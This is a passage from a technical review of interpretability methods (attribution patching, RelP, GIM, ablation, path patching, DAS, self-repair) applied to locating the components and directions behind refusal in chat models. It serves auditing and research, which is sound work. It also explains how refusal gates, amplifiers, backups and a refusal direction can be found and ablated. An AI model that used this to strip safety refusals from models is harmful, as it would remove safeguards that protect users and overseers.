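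The result also depends on the reference point, where the path starts. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that credit a prediction to the parts of its input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions and that authors should report the reference point and the path. For refusal, the harmless prompt in a matched pair is a natural reference. A researcher without a matched pair may use zero instead, but the score then estimates a different quantity, the effect of silencing the component.

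Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces nonlinear operations with linear approximations fitted to the current prompt, so it needs only one backward pass. It passes credit back from the output one layer at a time and preserves the total at each layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a version called RelP. RelP fixes the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the sigmoid in the MLP's activation function, SiLU(x) = x × sigmoid(x), at their current values.

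At x = 1, SiLU is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. RelP uses the constant 0.73 in place of the slope, so it predicts the change exactly when x falls to 0. Its prediction can be far off for other comparison values. If x falls to −3, SiLU drops by 0.87, but RelP predicts a drop of 2.92.

RelP also halves the gradient at multiplications, such as the one inside Llama's MLP layers, where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. Suppose a component's output is x and, with the sigmoid held constant, both numbers equal x. If x falls from 3 to 0, their product falls from 9 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a fall of 18 because it counts the component once through each number. Halving the gradient gives the correct fall of 9.

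Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP did better in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation.

Because RelP holds attention weights constant, it assigns no attribution to a gate that triggers refusal by changing where the amplifiers attend. Ordinary attribution patching assigns such a gate some attribution, unless the attention is saturated.

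### Connections and attribution graphs

A component's score doesn't reveal which later components carry its effect. Edge attribution patching splits the score by connection. In the notation of Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the score for the connection from component i to component j is

(aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂Y/∂hⱼ

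where hⱼ is the input to j. The slope now starts at the point where j reads the residual stream, so the score covers only what i does by way of j. In the sigmoid example, the gate's 0.37 splits into 0.05 for its connection to the output and 0.08 for its connection to each amplifier. The split reveals the gate's position upstream of the amplifiers, which DLA could not, but each connection inherits the error from saturation.

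This finer detail is still cheap. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 connections they defined in GPT-2 in 1.6 seconds over 100 examples.

Attribution graphs draw such connections between learned features instead of heads and neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for each MLP layer, called a transcoder, which imitates the layer with a much larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) did this for an 18-layer language model and traced how features activate one another on a given prompt. (OpenAI's latent attribution also scores learned features with a first-order estimate.)

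The tracing holds attention weights, normalisation and other nonlinear steps at their values on that prompt. Everything between two features is then linear, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of a connection as the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that together explain 80% of the effect on the final logit, then the connections that explain 95% of what remains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

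*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* acknowledges that the connection strengths are exact direct effects but leave out any influence on attention patterns. If a feature triggers a refusal by making a later head attend to the dangerous word in a request, that influence gets no connection, however strong it is. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this gap with ACC++, which identifies the signals that make a head attend to a particular token.

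Transcoders also imitate MLP layers imperfectly. The graph represents the difference between the real output and the imitation as an error node, which has no interpretation and no inputs, so tracing stops there. How much passes through these nodes varies, and *DifFRACT* (2026) measured it in text-to-image models. Other features supplied 84% of the input that the graph had to explain for features that process the text, but 46% for features that process the image, where error nodes supplied 30%. Those figures don't carry over to refusal in a chat model, but they show why an auditor should ask for the error share before trusting a graph. If a refusal gate's activity falls mostly in the error nodes, the graph will contain no feature for it.

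Arora and colleagues avoid error nodes by tracing the model's own neurons. Their circuits were about as small as those built from learned features, but their method still freezes the attention weights.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured how far attribution patching scores differ from true effects, and looked for the source of the difference. With δ for the change in activation, a′ − a, Taylor's theorem gives the next term that the straight line leaves out:

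error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives. It describes how the slopes change, so δᵀHδ measures how sharply the refusal score (or any other output measure) curves along the direction of the patch.

Most of the error comes from how the later network responds to the patch, just as the error in the sigmoid example comes from the amplifiers and not the gate. The component's own curvature, such as that of a neuron's activation function, does not predict the error. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

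The Hessian term provides a warning sign that doesn't require any patching:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |attribution patching score|)

A reliability score near 0 means that the bend is small compared with the estimate. Around 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the sign may be wrong. For the gate, the second derivative at g = 1 is −3.15, so the score is 3.15 / (2 × 0.37), or about 4.3, which is well above the level at which the sign may be wrong. Computing the score for every component takes about three times as long as a backward pass.

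Adding the same term to the estimate also corrects part of the error, raising the gate's score from 0.37 to 1.94. The score is still less than half of the true 4.79 because the curve bends most sharply near the middle, not at g = 1. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting at each one gives 4.82.

The reliability score can miss the error if the switch is steeper. If each amplifier writes 1.2 × sigmoid(30g − 15), the curve has almost no slope or bend at g = 1. Attribution patching then attributes 0.05 to the gate, while the true loss is 4.85. The reliability score is 0.013, low enough to suggest that the estimate is reliable. When a component may feed a fully saturated switch, a low score is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

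For attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that inaccurate. The score performed much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

Their main measure of accuracy is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives the results for attention heads on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right one of two names, continuing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and recalling a fact.

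| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| GPT-2 | Years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | too costly |
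| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

The correction works well on names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error because the change in activation is too large to correct at once, and the estimate overshoots. Facts are the hardest case, with errors of 41% or more in the table even after five steps.

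Curvature probably doesn't explain all of that remaining error. With enough steps, integrated gradients should agree exactly with activation patching, yet it leaves about as much error on facts as the five-step correction does. On names in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, so adding steps didn't reduce it. Some of the error may come from a mismatch in how the two methods measure an effect.

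The estimates are much better for a typical attention head, with a median error of 4% to 7% in four models. They are worse for other components, with a median error of 33% to 35% for neurons measured before their activation function and 46% for whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correction reduced the error for those MLP layers to 16%. Errors in MLP estimates matter for refusal because Weng and colleagues found that late MLP layers write most of the refusal signal.

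Head L4.H11 in GPT-2 had the 7th-largest true effect of the model's 144 heads on the name task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The Hessian correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, which correctly flagged the original estimate as unreliable.

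L4.H11 was an exception on that task, where attribution patching still found 95% of the true top 20. Its rankings were less dependable in other settings. Across several models and tasks, the correlation between estimated and true rankings ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2's year task, attribution patching identified 70% of the true top five heads, and the five-step correction identified 83%.

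### Scores that ignore compensation

Edin and colleagues found another way for gradients to vanish, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, and the first two positions carry the same information. The output is 1. If an intervention removes the head's attention to one of the first two positions, softmax shifts the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the intervention removes attention to both.

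The gradient has the same blind spot. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, and gⱼ the change in the output per unit of weight there. Then the slope for position j's attention score, its input to softmax, is

sⱼ × (sum over the other positions k of sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ))

When the positions that receive attention are equally useful, the differences gⱼ − gₖ are zero, and the slope is also zero. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined.

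GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes the backward pass in three ways. It recomputes softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads attention over more positions so that the differences no longer cancel. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, and it halves gradients at multiplications, as relevance propagation does. These changes are meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together.

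GIM had the best average result on a public benchmark for finding circuits. The test keeps only a method's highest-scoring connections, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains for circuits of different sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients that Edin and colleagues ran on every task and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. GIM was about level with integrated gradients on a second measure, how closely the circuit matches the full model.

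Zhang and Wang got the opposite result when they scored heads one at a time. GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the names task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, three times as high as attribution patching's. On the facts task in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM identified 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

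These results are compatible because the two tests measure different effects. When activation patching changes a single head, softmax and normalisation can compensate, and the measured effect includes that compensation. GIM is designed to leave much of it out, so it overstates the effect of changing only one head. Removing hundreds of connections at once leaves less room for compensation, so GIM's assumption is more accurate in that test. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on whether the change would affect several interacting attention scores, and acknowledge that GIM assumes it always would.

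Results for single heads are also mixed. In a smaller comparison by Zhang and Wang, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM's error across attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. GIM may improve the estimate for a typical head while making it worse for the few that matter most.

An auditor could reasonably use both kinds of score. Attribution patching is suited to checking whether damage to one head could disable refusals. GIM is closer to identifying which heads jointly produce refusals, and would matter more if fine-tuning weakened many of them together.

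### Errors that recur

Averaging over more prompts may not remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to have the same sign and a similar size on every prompt of a task. In an example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

This regularity makes correction possible. On a single prompt, their method patches a small sample of components that covers the whole range of scores, then adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all the components it hasn't patched. It uses the remaining computing time to patch the highest-scoring components. For neurons in three models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 11% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to patch high-scoring components.

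The median error has to come from a representative sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the highest-scoring components, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings. So an auditor who patches the top-ranked components and finds their scores accurate has learned little about the lower-ranked ones, where a missed gate would be.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each head's usual error from earlier prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. For name completion in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Smaller errors did not reliably improve the list of top components. On single prompts, this method and the rival method both found nearly all of the true top ten, and for averages over many prompts, the results did not establish a gain. So far, the corrections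 have improved the size of the scores more than they have helped find components that a ranking missed.

### Why refusal could be different

None of these error figures were measured on refusal, although researchers have used similar first-order scores to rank weights by their contribution to refusal. The tasks are mostly name completion, factual recall and number comparison, with some grammar, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of them have a single correct token, whereas a model can begin a refusal in several ways.

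Most of the prompt pairs are also simpler than those in refusal research, because Zhang and Wang usually changed one token, often to a random one. A harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart may differ by several words, which can produce larger changes in activation, and the Hessian term grows with the square of the change. In their one test with larger edits, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the correction still removed 54% of the error in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

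The choice of output measure is a smaller concern. Zhang and Wang mostly used the log-probability of the correct token, but they compared several measures for neurons in one layer of Pythia-410M. The error was 39% for a logit difference, which is the form a refusal score takes, and 41% for log-probability.

The error that saturation causes in refusal attribution is harder to estimate from other tasks, because safety training may have produced components that switch more or less sharply than those that handle names and dates. Researchers can measure this error by patching a representative sample of a chat model's components on matched refusal prompts and comparing the results with the gradient scores.

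## Interventions that test whether a component is necessary

An attribution score estimates how a refusal would change if a component changed. In an intervention, researchers change the component, rerun the model and measure the result, so they judge attribution scores by interventions. But the result depends on what they replace the component's activation with, which later components they allow to respond to the change, and what they measure. Changing these choices can change whether the same attention head looks necessary.

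### What to put in a component's place

Later layers always read something from a component, so removing it means replacing its activation with another value. There are four common choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average over a set of prompts.
- *Resample ablation* uses its value on another prompt, drawn at random from the set.
- *Optimal ablation* uses the single constant that does the least damage on average, which a researcher finds by gradient descent.

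Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation because replacing a component's output can hurt the model's performance in two ways. The replacement deletes the component's information about the prompt, which is the loss a necessity test should measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a mix of signals that never occurred in training.

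Suppose a head outputs 10 on harmless prompts and 12 on harmful ones, and the later layers compute a refusal score of 2 × (a − 11), where a is the head's output. The score is −2 on harmless prompts and 2 on harmful ones, a gap of 4.

| Replacement on a harmful prompt | Value of a | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −22 |
| Mean over harmful and harmless prompts | 11 | 0 |
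| Value from a random prompt of either type | 10 or 12 | −2 or 2 |
| Mean over harmful prompts only | 12 | 2 |

Zero ablation lowers the score by 24, six times the gap, because zero is far from the head's normal outputs. The average over harmful prompts in the last row instead makes the head look unnecessary, because it keeps whatever those prompts have in common, including the signal that they are harmful. Optimal ablation has the same problem if the researcher fits the constant on harmful prompts alone. A test of refusal needs a set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts.

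With a suitable set of prompts, optimal ablation does the least damage of any method whose replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant can't do more damage than that average. Any extra damage under the other methods must come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared the methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage under the older methods therefore came from the replacement.

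All four methods also remove everything else the component does. Removing a head that helps the model parse English will affect refusals, as will removing one that recognises dangerous requests. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend activation patching in most situations, because the replacement activation comes from a prompt that differs only in the property under study.

### Swapping activations in both directions

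Activation patching on a matched pair can run in either direction. Putting a component's harmless activation into the harmful run measures necessity, and putting its harmful activation into the harmless run measures sufficiency. Both are shares of the gap in the endpoint Y between the two original runs, so 0% means the swap left Y unchanged and 100% means it closed the whole gap. Values can also fall below 0% or above 100%. In the earlier example of a gate and four amplifiers, the gate scores 100% on both measures, and each amplifier scores about 25% on both.

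Averaging percentages over pairs can overstate a swap's effect. Suppose a swap changes Y by 0.1 on two pairs whose gaps are 0.1 and 10. It closes 100% of the first gap and 1% of the second, which average to about 50%, although it closes only 2% of the total gap. Frank avoids this by dividing the average change by the average gap. Frank also uses a different endpoint from the refusal score. It measures how unlikely the model's own answer to the benign prompt becomes, per token, when that answer follows the harmful prompt.

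With the AND and OR gates introduced earlier, the two directions find different components. Suppose head A detects a dangerous subject, head B detects a request for instructions, and a later component, C, starts the refusal. All three are 1 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the benign one, and Y equals C.

| How C combines A and B | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A | Necessity of C | Sufficiency of C |
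|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| OR: needs either | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who only removes components will miss both heads of an OR gate, and one who only inserts activations will miss both heads of an AND gate. Mueller recommends running both tests and keeping any component that passes either.

Testing both removal and insertion can still miss components that matter. If C needs any two of three detectors, removing one leaves the two it needs, and inserting one isn't enough, so each detector scores 0% on both tests. Swapping two at once would reveal them, but Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads form 662,976 pairs. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a group one component at a time.

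The effect of a group of components can also exceed the sum of their individual effects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the activations of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak effect 40% to 75% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

C scores 100% throughout the table, although it only passes on what A and B detect. When a researcher copies a late component's activation from the harmful run, the copy already reflects what earlier components did in that run. High sufficiency for a late component is therefore weak evidence about where a refusal begins.

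Both tests also miss components that respond to something the two prompts share, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the direction of the swap. For example, if the benign prompt also asks for instructions, head B scores 0% on both tests, even with an AND gate. Zhang and Nanda saw this effect with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". When they changed only the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads known to copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three.

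### Following one route

An ordinary swap can't distinguish a head that acts through an amplifier from one that acts on the output directly while the amplifier boosts its signal. Path patching can, because it lets the changed activation travel along one route only. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, gives the procedure. To test the route from a gate to one amplifier:

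1. Run both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the harmful prompt with the gate's benign activation, hold every other head at its original value, and save what the amplifier would now compute.
3. Run the harmful prompt normally, except that the amplifier takes the saved value, and measure the refusal score.

In the gate example, each of the four routes through an amplifier accounts for 1.2 of the refusal score, and the direct route to the output accounts for 0.05.

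This procedure freezes attention heads but recomputes MLP layers, so a "direct" route in *Interpretability in the Wild* can pass through any number of MLP layers. This matters for refusal because late MLP layers write most of the signal. A gate that acts through those layers could have a large direct effect under this procedure but a DLA near zero. Measuring the direct effect alone requires freezing the MLP layers too.

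*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized path patching into a way to state and test claims about which routes through a model carry a behaviour. Testing routes and testing components can give very different results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components in text-copying circuits, instead of only the chosen connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

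A related method, causal scrubbing, tests what information a route carries. Suppose we hypothesize that a gate passes on only whether a request is harmful. Replacing its activation on a request about picking locks with its activation on a request about poison should then leave the refusal unchanged. If the swap weakens the refusal, the gate must carry more specific information.

### Knocking out a gate and measuring what follows

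Path patching needs a separate test for each route. Removing a gate, rerunning the model and recomputing every later component's DLA is a quicker way to find which of them depend on the gate. In the example, each amplifier's DLA drops from 1.2 to 0. Frank uses this test on refusal by setting the candidate head's output to zero.

Knocking out the gate can affect the amplifier through any route between them, so the result can't show that the amplifier reads the gate directly. Components that run before the gate are a useful check, since the knockout can't affect what they write. In Gemma-2-2B, Frank still found a small drop in the DLA of one earlier head, probably because removing the gate changed the divisor in the final normalisation. Small drops in later heads could have the same cause. Keeping the divisor at its original value in both measurements would rule that out.

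Measuring effects on a later component can also reveal causes that measuring effects on the output misses. Mueller examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M. It contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained how that feature arose, because the search had kept only links that affected the output. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on the feature's activation. The new circuit began with features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then features for increasing sequences. An auditor could search for a refusal gate in the same way, by measuring which components affect a known amplifier.

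A model may still refuse after an amplifier's direct logit attribution drops, because the other amplifiers may be enough to cause refusal or later components may compensate for the loss.

### Removing a direction

A component's activation is a long vector, and refusal may depend on only part of it. If r is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of interest, then

x′ = x − (x · r) r

removes that direction and keeps the rest. For x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A researcher can do this to one component's output or to the whole residual stream, as Arditi and colleagues did with a refusal direction. Removing a direction from the residual stream tests whether refusal depends on that signal at all. It can't identify the component that wrote the signal, because it erases the contribution of every component at once.

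This is zero ablation along one direction, so it shares the risk that zero is an unusual value. Swapping avoids the problem. If x_B is the activation from the benign run, the swap gives x the value of x_B along r and leaves everything else alone:

x′ = x + ((x_B − x) · r) r

Some experiments do more than remove a direction. When ranking heads, Frank subtracts the component along the direction five times. If the direction lies along the first axis, this turns (3, 4) into (−12, 4), so the component points the opposite way at four times its original strength. A large effect shows that the direction can influence the endpoint, but it may overstate how much the model relies on the direction at normal strength.

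### Activations the model never produces

Every replacement so far can create a combination of activations that no real prompt would cause. Zhang and Nanda found clear signs of this when they compared two ways of making the second prompt for the name task. They either exchanged one name for another or added random noise to the name's encoding, a method made popular by earlier work on factual recall. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name put 58% of their attention on it. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer this attention, the logit difference recovered completely after a name exchange but only about halfway after noise, which suggests that the noise had also disrupted other parts of the mechanism.

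*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is often harmless, but in constructed examples the unusual activations switched on pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the output still matched the researcher's hypothesis.

Checking that activations look normal only partly helps. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in pretrained models and then training interventions to produce a given answer. The trained interventions used the hidden pathways whenever those were easier. Projecting the activations back onto their natural range exposed only some of these cases, and none for one combination of model and task.

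Trained interventions need particular care because training rewards a large effect. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher trains a direction so that replacing one prompt's activation along it with another prompt's makes the model give the second prompt's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) asks why swapping along such a direction often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation, even though the full swap includes the same change.

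Their explanation starts from the straight-line approximation behind attribution patching. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. Swapping everything changes the output by w · Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(w · d) × (d · Δ)

These effects add up to w · Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

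Suppose two prompts' activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the activation's dot product with w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.21, and swapping only the perpendicular component changes it by −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the difference between the prompts, so the full swap has no effect. Swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, because it uses the difference along Δ to move the activation partly along w, where the prompts do not differ. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) called this effect an illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, though Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can reveal real causal structure.

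Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, swapping the entire activation has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Swapping only along a direction that DAS trained with its usual loss had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large. When they trained the direction to match the full effect, the median result was within 3% of the target, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

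In six smaller models, trained directions had a larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, they changed the output even though the full swap had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small, but in a movie-review task, the trained direction at one verb in layer 10 produced 86% of the effect of changing the whole prompt, while swapping everything there produced 9%. With attention weights held fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%, so it had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

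Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the same geometry recurs in them. On held-out prompts about cities and other entities, trained directions still exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could. The appropriate control is the full swap at the same place. If the trained direction has a larger effect than the full swap, the excess isn't evidence that the model uses that place more. If the full swap has no effect, the trained direction shows a way to change the model, not how the model normally works.

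Tanyel and Ayvaz studied base models and swaps along a direction, so their numbers don't apply to removing a refusal direction from a chat model. Refusal directions are also usually computed as differences between average activations rather than trained to produce an effect. In their tests, results for directions of that type stayed close to those for the full swap.

### Damage, endpoints and chance

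Suppose the refusal score is 3 on harmful prompts and −3 on harmless ones. Removing the mechanism behind refusals should give about −3 on both, while scrambling the model would move both scores toward 0. The score on harmful prompts falls in either case, so researchers also have to test the intervention on harmless prompts to tell the two apart.

A researcher can also compare the candidate component with random components at the same depth. In an exploratory check on 20 prompt pairs, knocking out Frank's candidate gate in Qwen3-8B weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The researcher should also check whether the model keeps its capabilities, either with ordinary benchmarks or by measuring how much the intervention shifts its next-token probabilities on unrelated text. Gibberish counts as a non-refusal in a simple refusal rate,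 so the researcher should count incoherent replies separately.

The choice of endpoint can hide a component's effect. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the correct name's score, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability. The correct name's probability was already 0.03 on the altered prompts, so restoring the head couldn't lower it by more than that. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference, which has no such floor. The same problem affects refusal on harmless prompts, where the probability of refusing is near zero. A component that suppresses refusals there will have almost no measurable effect unless the endpoint is a logit difference.

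For what users will see, though, the model has to write full replies under the intervention.

Testing many components also produces false positives. If none of 1,152 heads had any effect and the measurement errors followed a normal distribution, about 26 would score more than two standard deviations above zero. A researcher should therefore pick candidates on one set of prompts and measure them on another, preferably with different topics and wording. The constant in optimal ablation is also fitted to a particular set of prompts, so it should be tested on another set in the same way. Frank adds a statistical check for the candidates that reach the swapping stage. The check randomly flips the signs of the results for each prompt pair, records the best score among all ten heads, and repeats this 10,000 times. The best head's actual score should be higher than nearly all of the scores recorded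 this way.

| Question | Test | Endpoint | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal depend on this component? | Put its harmless activation into the harmful run | Refusal score | Random components at the same depth |
| Can it start a refusal? | Put its harmful activation into the harmless run | Refusal score | Its activation from another harmless prompt |
| Does it act through a particular later component? | Path patching | Refusal score | Other routes from the same component |
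| Which later components respond to it? | Knockout, then re-measurement | DLA of later components | Components that run before it |
| Does the refusal depend on a direction? | Remove the direction or swap along it | Refusal score | Random directions; harmless prompts |
| Does a trained direction reflect normal operation? | Swap the whole activation at the same place | Same as for the trained direction | Attention weights held fixed |
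| Would users see a difference? | Keep the intervention on while the model writes its reply | Refusal rate of judged replies | Retained capability; incoherent replies counted separately |

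## Ablations that change little: compensation and redundancy

An intervention can also miss a cause. Removing a component that contributes to the output may barely change it, because later components then receive a different residual stream and some may compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. They have measured it mostly in models that complete names and facts, so how common it is in refusal has to be tested separately.

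### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output in the name-completion task. To check for others, the researchers knocked out all three at once, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and found heads that had taken over the copying, the eight strongest of which they called "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

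One suspected cause of compensation after ablation is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favours models with spare components. But McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required.

Their study used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared the direct effect with the total effect, which they measured by replacing the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer destroys its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

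To find out why, they removed one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later one:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after removal − direct effect before)

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that when an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often raised the predicted token's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was gone. Compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

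### Self-repair after removing one head

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead, and used ordinary text, typically a million tokens of it. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

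Models from several families compensated for the removal of many later-layer heads, an effect called self-repair, but the compensation was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, a model might compensate fully on one token and hardly at all on another, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the removal. An average over prompts can therefore hide cases where removing the head did severe damage.

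Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation alone. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. They recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream most.

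Another part of the repair comes from neurons that had been partly cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

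### A gate with a backup

The earlier example had a gate, g, and four amplifiers that each write 1.2g. Now add a backup. On harmful prompts it writes

max(0, 3 − the amplifiers' sum)

and on harmless prompts it writes nothing, because it also needs a sign of harm that reaches it without passing through the gate. The refusal scores of the intact model are unchanged, at 2.85 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one.

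| Intervention on the harmful prompt | Amplifiers' sum | Backup writes | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 0 | 2.85 |
| Remove the backup | 4.8 | removed | 2.85 |
| Remove one amplifier | 3.6 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Remove two amplifiers | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.05 |
| Remove all four amplifiers | 0 | 3 | 1.05 |
| Remove the gate | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Remove the gate and the backup | 0 | removed | −2.00 |

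Removing the gate made the model answer when there was no backup, but with the backup present, the score falls only to 1 and the model still most likely refuses. The gate's necessity is 1.85 / 4.85, or 38%, when measured by the refusal score, and zero when measured by whether a refusal opener remains the most likely first token. Only removing both the gate and the backup lowers the score to −2.

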